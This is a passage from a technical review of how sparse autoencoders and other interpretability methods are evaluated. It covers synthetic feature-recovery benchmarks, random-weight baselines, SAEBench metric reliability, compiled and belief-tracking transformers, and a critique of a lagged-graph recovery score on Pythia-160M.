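Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five types of SAE. They trained five seeds per setting, with an average of 15 to 45 active latents per sample (L0). The standard type uses an L1 penalty, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent. BatchTopK keeps the largest latent activations across a batch, so the number per sample can vary. A Matryoshka SAE is a BatchTopK SAE in which the first 128, the first 512 and the first 2,048 latents must each reconstruct the input activation without the rest. Matching Pursuit picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next.

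Matryoshka SAEs had the best GT-MCC and firing F1 overall, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction but scored poorly on both measures of recovery. JumpReLU and BatchTopK came in between, close to each other. Someone who chose an SAE by reconstruction error would therefore have picked one of the worst at finding the planted features.

The best firing F1 was only about 0.88. Logistic regression probes, which learn from the true labels, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The activations therefore contain almost all the information a linear classifier needs to detect these features, but the SAEs, which train without labels, miss some of it.

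Reducing the dimensions from 1,536 to 256 while keeping the 16,384 features makes the directions overlap more. Variance explained fell for every type except Matching Pursuit, where it rose while GT-MCC and F1 dropped. Matching Pursuit searches the whole dictionary for the latent that best fits the remaining error, and more overlap means a wrong latent can remove more of that error. The best of 4,096 random directions removes about 1% of a vector's squared length in 1,536 dimensions, but about 5% in 256.

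Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that more expressive encoders may generally overfit in this way, but a later result makes that less likely. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) presents BeFOND, which also infers the active latents step by step and had the highest GT-MCC at every level of overlap tested. In BeFOND, latents with overlapping directions suppress each other, and a prior on how often each latent is active counterbalances the reconstruction error. Matching Pursuit has no such prior and selects latents only to reduce the error.

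BeFOND also rescales the dictionary's updates to compensate for how rarely some features are active. Under ordinary gradient descent, the average update to a feature's direction is proportional to how often the feature is active, so in SynthSAEBench-16k the dictionary would learn the rarest features about 800 times more slowly than the most common one. The Adam optimiser, which most SAEs use, reduces this difference but doesn't eliminate it. When Vafaii and colleagues gave each method 16,384 latents, one for every true feature, BeFOND detected the rarest quarter of the features better than all the SAEs they compared it with.

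### High reconstruction with almost no recovery

The gap between reconstruction and recovery can be much wider. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 independent features with random directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 were active per sample. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both settings matched the true values.

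When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 true features. Only three of them had a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The TopK SAE, which keeps exactly 20 latents on every sample, recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to its stricter sparsity, which allows fewer alternative solutions.

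In a more realistic version, the features' frequencies ranged from about 6% of samples down to 0.0003%. All four SAE types explained around 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data without finding the rarer features.

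Geometry can explain the result for equally common features, where frequency can't. In 100 dimensions, the closest of 3,200 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with any given vector, so projecting out that direction removes about 12% of the vector's squared length. A combination of 20 well-chosen wrong directions can remove far more.

The data contained enough information, in principle, to recover the planted features. Any 100 random directions in 100 dimensions are linearly independent, so the spark condition of Zhou and Klindt holds as long as no more than 50 features are active at once, which is almost always the case here. TopK's success shows that training can find the features too, so the failure of the other three types was a failure of training.

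The test is harder than it looks, though. Korznikov and colleagues chose 3,200 features to imitate real SAEs, which often have 32 times as many latents as dimensions. But how much the feature directions overlap depends mostly on the number of dimensions and much less on this ratio. At the same ratio in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the closest neighbour of a random direction would have a cosine similarity of about 0.09, compared with about 0.35 in 100 dimensions. In this toy dataset, even a researcher who knew all the true directions and chose the 20 with the largest projections would identify only about seven of the 20 active features. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic setting could only be harder because real features are correlated, but real activations also have more dimensions, which makes the problem easier.

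The ranking of SAE types also varies between studies. Korznikov and colleagues trained their four types on SynthSAEBench too and measured the average best cosine similarity between true and learned features. At an L0 of 100, TopK scored 0.825, JumpReLU 0.499, BatchTopK 0.489 and Matryoshka 0.375. Matryoshka came last here but first for Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who did not include plain TopK. The two studies used different scores and L0 values. Their rankings also partly reflect different training settings, including a modified loss that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave their Matryoshka SAEs to revive latents that had stopped firing.

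### Baselines with a random half

Researchers must use substitute scores for language models. Korznikov and colleagues tested how well an SAE does on these scores when its learning is restricted. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions. In the frozen-decoder version, the feature directions are random and never change. In the soft-frozen-decoder version, each direction can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder weights stay random, and the SAE learns only the decoder and the thresholds at which features fire.

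The table gives results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds. Sparse probing measures the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the one or five latents that best separate two classes of text, such as positive and negative reviews. Causal editing uses a test called RAVEL, in which the experimenter changes, for example, latents for "Paris" so that the model places the city in Japan. The score also depends on whether other facts, such as the language spoken there, stay the same.

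| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

A fourth score, AutoInterp, measures how well a language model, given a short description of a latent, can predict when it fires. The trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

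Korznikov and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the baselines match trained SAEs. Across two SAE types, two models and three layers in all, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every score in the table. But the gaps are small given how severely the baselines are restricted, and a paper that reported 0.69 on probing or 0.73 on causal editing without a baseline would look like a success.

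The soft-frozen decoder has the most striking results, but it is also the least random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any latent, which rules out a close match but not a partial one. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with an unrelated direction, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction in 2,304 dimensions, so each latent can learn a good deal. Raising the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the causal editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, and freezing the directions completely, from the same kind of random start, lowered it to 0.56. Causal editing therefore seems to benefit from learned directions. Single-latent probing shows no such trend, with scores of 0.66, 0.64 and 0.67 in the same three settings.

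Probing can hardly show whether an SAE's decoder is good, because it never uses the decoder. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) shuffled the decoder directions of a trained SAE so that every latent had the wrong one. The five-latent probing score stayed at 0.86 and the AutoInterp score at 0.79, while the causal editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. A frozen decoder is therefore a weak control for probing and AutoInterp, because these scores evaluate the encoder, which can still learn. The relevant baseline is an SAE with a frozen encoder. On single-latent probing, the gap to the trained SAE is 0.08 with a frozen encoder, compared with 0.03 with a frozen decoder.

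Chanin also tested an SAE with random encoder and decoder weights and a threshold set to give the usual number of active latents. It scored 0.74 on five-latent probing and 0.29 on causal editing. The probing accuracy looks good only against the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

### Which substitute scores follow recovery

Baselines show how much of a score is possible without learning, but not whether a higher score means better features. Chanin tested whether it does on SynthSAEBench, where SAEs can also be scored against the planted features. He trained 35 SAEs of five types and built synthetic versions of three tests from SAEBench, the standard suite for evaluating SAEs. One probing task, for example, was to predict whether feature 1,347 was active. He then computed the rank correlation between each test's scores and GT-MCC.

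In Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), one of the other tests, the experimenter trains a classifier on biased data, for example data in which every doctor is male, then deletes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. In Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), deleting the latents for one class should damage the classifier for that class and leave the classifiers for related classes intact. The number in the table is how many latents the test uses or deletes.

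| Score | Correlation with GT-MCC | Score of a real SAE | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.70 | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Probing on 113 tasks, 1 latent | not tested | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.65 | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | −0.64 | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 10 latents | −0.03 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| Causal editing | cannot be tested | 0.706 | 0.004 |
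| AutoInterp | cannot be tested | 0.839 | 0.016 |

The last two columns come from a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B, which Chanin evaluated five times with different random seeds. Since the SAE never changed, all the variation is measurement noise. The smallest reliable difference is how far apart two SAEs' scores must be, with one evaluation each, for noise to be an unlikely explanation. For TPP with 10 latents, this difference is larger than the score itself.

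Sparse probing does best among the tests with known answers. It stays positively correlated with GT-MCC for simple features and for combinations of two or three features. Its correlation with the firing F1 is weaker, because the classifier learns its own threshold and can ignore a latent that fires too often. Probe accuracy also saturates. With 16 latents, nearly all the SAEs scored above 0.99 on single features, while their GT-MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

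Chanin constructed a perfect SAE from the true directions and activations, and it scored lower on SCR with 10 latents than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents, better SAEs tended to get lower SCR scores. On Gemma-2-2B, SCR and TPP scores with 500 latents also fell as training went on. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

The noise figures also help interpret the comparison with frozen baselines. Korznikov and colleagues based their AutoInterp scores on a single run with 200 latents. In Chanin's runs of that size, the standard deviation between repetitions was about 0.01. A difference between 0.90 and 0.88 is therefore too small to support a claim that one SAE is better, but it isn't evidence that the two are equally good.

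The problem is worse for small design choices. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each and computed 34 scores. Only seven scores showed differences between variants that were clearly larger than the differences between seeds. Four of these measured reconstruction, two came from the 113-task version of probing, and one measured causal editing. Reconstruction was by far the most precise measure, which may explain why researchers rely on it, but the SAE with the best reconstruction can still recover the true features poorly.

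### From synthetic scores to a real network

A substitute score is worth reporting for a language model if it rises with recovery on planted features, ranks a perfect solution at the top and clearly separates trained models from suitable random ones. No score in the SAEBench audit has passed all three checks. Sparse probing comes closest, while causal editing and AutoInterp have not been tested against known features because they need real text or a real model. Low reconstruction error does not show that the features were recovered, even in the simplest synthetic data.

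This applies to the language model runs of Song and colleagues, which use the same kind of overcomplete dictionary, so a good reconstruction would not show that their latents are the right ones. The frozen baselines also suggest a way to check the graph. One could fix the decoder at random directions, train the encoder, $\hat B$ and $\hat M$ as usual, and ask people to judge the edges of this graph and the original without knowing which is which. If the edges from random directions look just as sensible, the plausibility of the original edges is weak evidence of recovery.

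Synthetic data could still be a poor guide to real activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they overlap or how deep their hierarchies go. They treat the benchmark as a minimum standard because its features are true linear directions, as SAEs assume, so an SAE that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model. This argument holds only if the planted problem is no harder than the real one in other respects, but the 100-dimensional dataset probably is harder.

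Conclusions can also depend on the generator's settings. Chanin repeated the SCR test on three variants of the synthetic data, with five trained SAEs for each. The correlation with GT-MCC was 0.90 when feature strengths varied more and −0.10 when features fired 1.5 times as often. Five SAEs are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but the difference is a reason not to calibrate a score on a single synthetic dataset.

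Evidence on whether synthetic results carry over to real models is mixed. On language models, as on SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs tend to do well despite poor reconstruction, while Matching Pursuit SAEs tend to do poorly despite good reconstruction. BeFOND's advantage also carried over. Vafaii and colleagues report that, with 524,288 latents on Gemma-2-2B, BeFOND scored 0.827 on causal editing, compared with 0.748 for a BatchTopK SAE trained on the same number of tokens. On single-latent probing over 113 tasks, BeFOND scored 0.789 and the best comparable SAE 0.774. Both gaps are well above the measurement noise. TopK's advantage did not carry over, because on real activations frozen TopK SAEs came about as close to their trained counterpart as frozen SAEs of other types did to theirs.

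Some features may not be single directions. A cyclical concept such as the time of year could lie on a circle, which takes up two dimensions, and an SAE might cover it with several latents for different seasons. One-to-one matching would count this as splitting even if the latents together described the circle well. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) plants 48 curves and surfaces, including circles, spheres and helices. TopK SAEs captured the dimensions occupied by each shape best at an intermediate level of sparsity. Even where they did not capture those dimensions well, further analysis of the latents could recover the shape. If language models store many concepts this way, a low GT-MCC on straight directions would be the wrong thing to worry about, and a recovered graph would need edges between groups of latents.

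## Small transformers whose internal variables are known

A recovery method that works on the synthetic activations discussed so far, generated from a formula, might fail on a language model's activations, which come from a transformer trained by gradient descent to predict text. Researchers have three ways to get a transformer whose internal variables they know, at least in part. They can write its weights themselves, train it to carry out a computation they specify, or train it on data from a known random process and derive what it must track to predict well.

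### Writing the weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations resemble the parts of a transformer. An operation on one token at a time becomes a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and an operation that combines information across tokens becomes an attention head. The compiler works out which values each variable can take, translates each operation, and assigns the results to layers. It stores each variable in dimensions of the activation vector that no other variable uses.

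One of their programs computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x". On the input "x a c x", an MLP first marks each "x", giving 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages these marks over the tokens so far, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiled network has 14 dimensions, and two of them contain these variables. A researcher can run a recovery method on the activations and compute an ordinary MCC.

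Even this tiny program breaks the assumption of fixed lag matrices in Song and colleagues' estimator. The average at token $t$ gives each earlier mark weight $1/t$, so a mark's influence shrinks as the text goes on. Such matrices can't represent that exactly, however well the method recovers the two variables.

Compiled networks also lack superposition, since every variable has its own dimensions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by compressing the activations with a learned matrix while freezing all the other weights. The counting network worked about as well with six dimensions as with 14. A network that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate after compression, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the originals was only about 0.8. The original network has a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, while the compressed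 version seems to encode the position as a single number. The compiler's labels therefore no longer described the network exactly, even though the training loss had penalised differences at every layer.

### Training a network to follow a known circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) keep the known computation but let gradient descent choose the weights. They assign each step of a compiled program to an attention head or an MLP in a new transformer. During training, they run the program and the transformer on one input, but in both they replace the value of a step with its value on another input. The loss is lower when the transformer's output matches the program's.

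This alone doesn't stop the transformer from doing part of the computation in components that have no assigned step, and Gupta and colleagues found that it often did. They therefore penalized any change in the output caused by swapping activations in those components. They trained each network until it passed both kinds of check on every validation example. The benchmark contains 86 of these networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one based on a simplified circuit for choosing which name completes a sentence. In the example they plot, the weights are distributed much like those of an ordinary trained network, while most of the compiled network's weights are zero.

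In these networks, unlike compiled ones, researchers know which head or MLP carries a variable but not in which direction. They can still compute the variable's value on each token from the program and look for a recovered latent that correlates with it. Gupta and colleagues suggest testing SAEs this way but didn't, because each network performs only one task and has too few variables to show superposition. They did test methods that search for a circuit's edges. ACDC, which finds edges by intervening on the network, clearly outperformed subnetwork probing. Earlier comparisons had found little difference between the two.

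### What a good predictor has to track

A hidden Markov model is a random process with a hidden state that changes over time and produces a visible letter at each step. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses one called Mess3, which has three states and the letters A, B and C, one for each state. At each step, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The resulting state then emits its own letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075.

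A network trained on these letters never receives the hidden state and can't infer it with certainty. The best it can do is give each state a probability based on the letters so far. This list of probabilities, $\eta$, is called the belief. If $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another while emitting letter $x$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief as

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

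where $\eta$ is a row vector and multiplying by the column of ones, $\mathbf{1}$, adds up the entries. For Mess3, the calculation has two steps. Before the next letter arrives, the probability of state $i$ becomes $0.05 + 0.85\,\eta_i$, because the state may have changed. The letter then multiplies this by 0.85 for the matching state and 0.075 for the others, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1 again.

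Suppose that the first three letters are A, B and C:

| Letters so far | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| A B C | 0.178 | 0.280 | 0.542 |

For the third row, accounting for a possible change of state first turns 0.850, 0.075 and 0.075 into 0.773, 0.114 and 0.114. Multiplying these by 0.075, 0.85 and 0.075 gives 0.058, 0.097 and 0.009, and dividing by their sum gives the values in the table. State A keeps a probability of 0.355 because the earlier A is still evidence for it.

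The belief depends only on the letters and the known matrices, so an experimenter can compute it exactly at every token. The experimenter then knows both the latent trajectory and the rule that updates it. If two beliefs imply different futures, an optimal predictor has to distinguish them, so this information must be somewhere in its activations. The theory doesn't imply that a linear map can read it out.

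### Beliefs in trained transformers

Shai and colleagues tested this on a transformer with four layers, one attention head per layer and 64-dimensional activations. They trained it to predict the next letter of Mess3 sequences up to ten tokens long, then fitted a linear regression from the final layer's activations to the exact beliefs. The beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle, and the regression reproduced it closely, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. This means a typical error of at most 0.02 in each probability.

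The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared on held-out data when the regression used only 20% of the inputs. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs between inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so it can't produce the fractal from arbitrary activations.

Mess3 is still an easy case, because the next letter's probabilities are exact linear functions of the belief. The probability of an A, for example, is $0.114 + 0.659\,\eta_A$. The final layer must contain this information to produce the output, so a good fit there doesn't show that the network represents anything beyond what it uses to predict the next letter.

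Shai and colleagues' second process, Random–Random–XOR, emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. An observer who doesn't know where the sequence started can have 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Shai and colleagues couldn't read these beliefs from any single layer, but they could from all the layers together. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-bit predictions. This is better evidence that the network represents the belief itself and not only the next-bit prediction, but because the belief is spread across layers, a method applied to one layer would miss part of it.

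### Several processes at once

A single belief provides little to test a graph on. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five independent processes in parallel, three of them Mess3. Each token is an arbitrary label for one of the 432 combinations of the five outputs, so the transformer does not receive the outputs separately. Tracking the five beliefs separately takes 10 dimensions, two for each process, while tracking one belief over all 243 combinations of states would take 242.

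After training, 11 dimensions explained 95% of the variance in the activations, whereas the joint belief would have needed 135. The subspaces for the five processes were also nearly orthogonal. Their separate dimensions added up to 14, and the five subspaces combined had 12.

The output layer may explain part of this. It has to compute each token's log probability, up to a constant, as a linear function of the normalised final activations. For independent processes, that log probability is a sum with one term per process. The terms span at most 12 dimensions here, so the output layer can compute it without the joint belief.

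Shai and colleagues tested more directly whether transformers favor separate variables by replacing a share of the tokens with random ones, which makes the beliefs depend on each other and tracking them separately inaccurate. At every noise level, the network first used about ten dimensions and added more only later in training. Transformers seem to learn separate variables first even when a joint description would predict better, although this could also be because the additive output makes that solution easy to find.

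Independent processes have no edges between them, so tests on them can reveal false edges but not missing ones. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) connects two processes so that each one's output becomes the other's input. The trained transformer again represented the two beliefs separately, and linear regression recovered both with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992.

This network's true graph has edges between the two beliefs only if the graph leaves out the tokens. Given the tokens, each belief updates independently of the other. Without them, each belief helps to predict the other's next value, because it predicts the output that the other process will receive. Song and colleagues' graph contains latents but no tokens, so the appropriate reference graph has these edges.

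Hiding some of the tokens also changes the variables. In another experiment, Ehrlich and colleagues removed one process's outputs from the data, so the exact belief no longer split into two parts and needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8. Explaining 95% of the variance took 27 dimensions on average in transformers trained on the reduced data, compared with 16 in those trained on all the tokens. This matters for language because text leaves out most of what influenced it.

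### How such a network could score a recovery method

The first step is to match recovered latents to the beliefs. MCC is too lenient for Mess3. The three probabilities always add up to 1, so they vary in a plane, and by symmetry each pair has a correlation of −0.5. A method that finds this plane but returns three evenly spaced directions rotated by an arbitrary angle still has an MCC of at least 0.87. Treating each process's belief as a block is more informative. The recovered latents for one block should predict its belief well and contain no information about the other blocks.

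The next step is to compare the lagged relation with the Bayesian update. The exact update is nonlinear, but its average over possible next letters is linear, and for Mess3 the average next value of $\eta_i$ is $0.05 + 0.85\,\eta_i$. A perfect linear estimator would therefore give a coefficient of 0.85 from each probability to its own next value and no other edges. But an estimator that had mixed the probabilities together would give the same result, as in the earlier example with equal self-effects, so a process whose states behave differently from one another would make a better test.

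The linear relation is also correct only on average. If the belief in state A is 0.85, it becomes 0.97 after another A and 0.36 after a B or C. The linear prediction is 0.77, which never occurs. Song and colleagues' model would have to treat the differences from this prediction, +0.20 and −0.42, as noise. If the belief is one third, the differences are +0.52 and −0.26, so the noise depends on the earlier latent, which the model doesn't allow. A stricter comparison would check the predicted belief separately for each letter.

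The last step is to change a recovered latent and see whether the output changes as Bayes' rule predicts. Replacing the belief (0.85, 0.075, 0.075) with (0.075, 0.85, 0.075) should lower the probability of an A from 0.67 to 0.16 and raise the probability of a B from 0.16 to 0.67. Ehrlich and colleagues ran this kind of test on their two connected processes. They replaced one process's belief in the activations with the belief from a different sequence, and the output moved about 98% of the way to the exact Bayesian prediction. Some other processes were harder to steer. Ehrlich and colleagues located the beliefs by regression on the true values, but a test of a recovery method would use the directions that the method found.

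None of these studies ran a temporal causal method, such as Song and colleagues' estimator, on a network with known beliefs. The nearest attempt, *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026), trained two-layer transformers on a process with four hidden states and six letters. It sorted the activations into four clusters with a standard algorithm, matched the clusters to the hidden states, and counted how often one cluster followed another. The table shows how far these transition frequencies are from the true ones, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The letters reveal the hidden state fairly well in the easy version and very little in the hard version.

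| Version | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the easy version, an untrained network did about as well as a trained one. Its random weights carry information about recent letters, which is enough to estimate the state in this version. Only the medium version showed a clear benefit from training. With linear regression on the exact beliefs, trained and untrained networks scored about equally in all three versions. An untrained network is therefore a necessary baseline, and comparison with shuffled labels isn't enough.

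The intervention results match the table on the hard version. Swapping in an activation from a different cluster changed the output more than swapping in one from the same cluster. The difference in KL divergence was 0.227 in the easy version, 0.072 in the medium one and 0.002 in the hard one. The transition test is somewhat too strict, because an ideal predictor's belief is continuous and often leaves the state of the process uncertain. Even perfect clustering of these beliefs would not generally reproduce the true transition matrix.

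*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) recovers variables but no graph. Levinson trained a small transformer on five independent processes with 432 tokens, then grouped SAE features whose directions lie close to a common subspace and fitted a triangle or similar shape to each group. Without using the true beliefs, the procedure found all five processes and the right number of dimensions for each. The average $R^2$ was 0.61, so the recovered beliefs were recognisable but far from exact. A graph method that used these latents would start with large errors in its inputs.

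### Knowing the process is not knowing the network

The data process determines what an ideal predictor needs to know, but not which variables a network uses to store it. Shai and colleagues (2024) point out that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences. They argue that every process has a canonical minimal description, and that researchers should look for the belief over its states. But this doesn't select a set of axes. In Mess3, the three state probabilities and the three next-letter probabilities are linear functions of each other, so either set could be the "true" latents.

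The storage doesn't have to be linear either. Rick Goldstein built a transformer by hand that predicts Random–Random–XOR perfectly even though no linear map recovers its beliefs. The good linear fits in trained networks therefore show what gradient descent tends to find. A network could also store several copies of a belief, or spread one over many features. An SAE might split the triangle between several features, as it might with a circle, and one-to-one matching would penalise this too.

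The intermediate steps can also differ from the ideal ones. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) report in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* that attention heads carry out a parallel, partial version of the Bayesian update, because the architecture doesn't let them apply the update one token at a time. A method that correctly recovered these partial results from a middle layer would score badly against the exact beliefs. But Piotrowski and colleagues can derive the geometry of the partial results from the theory, so an experimenter could use the partial results as the reference for that layer.

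Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any joint process of two series can be described as two components in feedback, and note that a process may have several such descriptions. There may therefore be several correct graphs, and which one a transformer tends to learn is an open question. Interventions show which subspaces the network uses, but they can't determine the axes within a subspace, because replacing the whole Mess3 plane has the same effect whichever axes are chosen.

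Compiled programs and trained circuits avoid most of these ambiguities, but they are less realistic. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled networks as a minimum requirement, and Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on their small networks won't be faithful on large ones. But in their own results, a gradient-based circuit-finding method did poorly on InterpBench, and they suspect this is because their training procedure leaves the gradients very small. If so, that failure doesn't predict failure on a language model.

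Scale is the hardest limit to get around. The processes in the 2024 study have three to five states and two or three letters, and combining more of them into one token quickly becomes impossible, since twenty Mess3 processes would need a vocabulary of 3.5 billion tokens. Networks trained on five processes have room to give each belief its own subspace, so they don't test whether a method can separate hundreds of latents that share dimensions. Shai and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that the pressure to keep variables separate should be even stronger in large models, because joint beliefs would need far more dimensions than those models have. This is plausible, but the experiment with hidden outputs suggests that the variables behind real text may not separate cleanly.

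Levinson also applied his procedure to Gemma-2-9B, a larger version of Gemma-2-2B, and selected 13 groups of features that looked like beliefs. In five of them, the position within the fitted shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did, while none of three random groups passed this test. With only three controls, there would be a 23% chance of seeing none pass even if random groups passed as often as the selected ones. The group that steered the model's text best seems to represent grammatical person. It scored 0.42, but one of the random groups scored 0.36.

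## Statistical checks on language model activations

Pythia-160M has no planted latents, so Song and colleagues had to judge their estimator's results on it by other means. They trained on 50 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection, mostly using 3,072 features. They then measured the strength of three relations known from the text, correlations between word pairs, and standard SAE scores. They also read through the strongest edges to see whether they made sense.

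### Three relations known from the text

Some kinds of text follow a fixed pattern, so a reader knows one relation that a lagged graph should contain. Song and colleagues collected legal passages that begin with "APPEALS" and end with "AFFIRMED", XML files in which an encoding label precedes tags such as "!DOCTYPE", and emails in which a row of dashes precedes words such as "subject" or "thanks". For each collection they also built a contrasting one without the pattern. They chose two features that fire in the pattern but not in the contrasting text, and looked up the coefficient between them in the pooled lag matrix. The relation recovery score is

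$$\frac{B_{ij}}{\text{sd}(B)}$$

where sd(B) is the standard deviation of all the entries in the matrix. The baseline was the regression on standard SAE features described earlier.

| Method | Legal | XML | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE plus regression | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Song and colleagues' estimator | 19.95 | 8.63 | 2.66 |

Song and colleagues planted nothing in the activations, although they call this experiment semi-synthetic. The matrix comes from the model they trained on general text, and they used the collections only to select the features. At best, the scores show that the method finds three chosen edges, but they give no evidence about how many false edges it adds. The table also has no scores for the contrasting text, where the relation should be absent.

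The larger problem is the score's denominator, the standard deviation of the other 9.4 million entries. If least squares estimates the coefficient of interest at 0.4, and estimation error gives the other entries a standard deviation of 0.1, the score is 4. An L1 penalty moves every estimate towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. This description is exact if the predictors are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If the amount is 0.2, the coefficient of interest falls to 0.2, about 95% of the other entries become zero, and their standard deviation falls to 0.011. The score rises to 19, close to the legal result, although the penalty has added no information. The same 300 or so unrelated entries are larger than the coefficient of interest before and after the penalty.

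A high score isn't unusual in a sparse matrix. If one entry in 400 is nonzero and all the nonzero entries have the same size, each nonzero entry scores 20.

The edge penalty may not be the main cause of sparsity here. In a sensitivity study with lags of up to five tokens, Song and colleagues report an L1 measure for the lag matrices of 0.0003 with no edge penalty and 0.0007 with the penalty they chose, so the entries were small even without it. Their noise penalty may explain this. It minimises the absolute error, so it favours the median outcome, whereas least squares gives the mean. Suppose "affirmed" is active, with value 1, 30% of the time twelve tokens after "appeals". Least squares gives a coefficient of 0.3, but minimising the absolute error gives 0, because "affirmed" is usually absent. At 60%, least squares gives 0.6 and minimising the absolute error gives 1. The noise penalty therefore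 removes weak relations and enlarges near-certain ones, which are the kind the three collections contain. This may be desirable in a graph, but a regression on SAE features with the same loss would do it too, so that regression is the baseline to compare with.

Pooling the lags also distorts the score, because the maximum over 20 lags is positive on average and the formula doesn't subtract the mean. If each lag had independent normal noise of equal size, a typical pair of unrelated features would score about 3.6, more than the email result. The regression baseline scores below 1, so its noise can't have had this form, but the score should still subtract the mean of the matrix.

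### How the pair was chosen

The choice of features also affects the score. Song and colleagues describe taking the "top fired" pair that meets their conditions, which suggests that they chose by activation rather than coefficient. That would be fair, but they don't report how many features qualified at each end. If ten did, there were 100 possible pairs, and the largest of 100 unrelated normal coefficients is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The email score of 2.66 would then be no better than chance if they had chosen the pair with the largest coefficient. Chance could produce much higher scores in a sparse matrix, where a few entries are very large relative to the standard deviation.

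The table gives one score per corpus and method, although Song and colleagues also trained with two other random seeds. Their appendix gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 20.02 for their method and 2.39 for the SAE baseline, but doesn't name the corpus. The 20.02 is close to their method's score on legal text in the table, but the 2.39 is well above all three baseline scores. Their method's ratio is about 8 times the baseline's in the appendix, compared with 37 times for legal text in the table.

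The rank of the chosen coefficient among all entries, or among pairs of features that fire equally often, would be more informative. Rank doesn't change when a penalty shrinks all coefficients by the same amount. Researchers could also compare the chosen coefficient with the reverse one, from "affirmed" to "appeals". If the reverse coefficient is about as large, the two features probably just occur in the same documents.

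### Word pairs and SAE scores

To test the features themselves, Song and colleagues took pairs of words that differ only in gender, number, comparison, tense or negation. For each pair, such as "king" and "queen", they computed the change in the latents and correlated it with the changes for other pairs in the same category. The average correlation exceeded 0.86 in every category, and rose above 0.93 when they used one pair's change as the ground truth.

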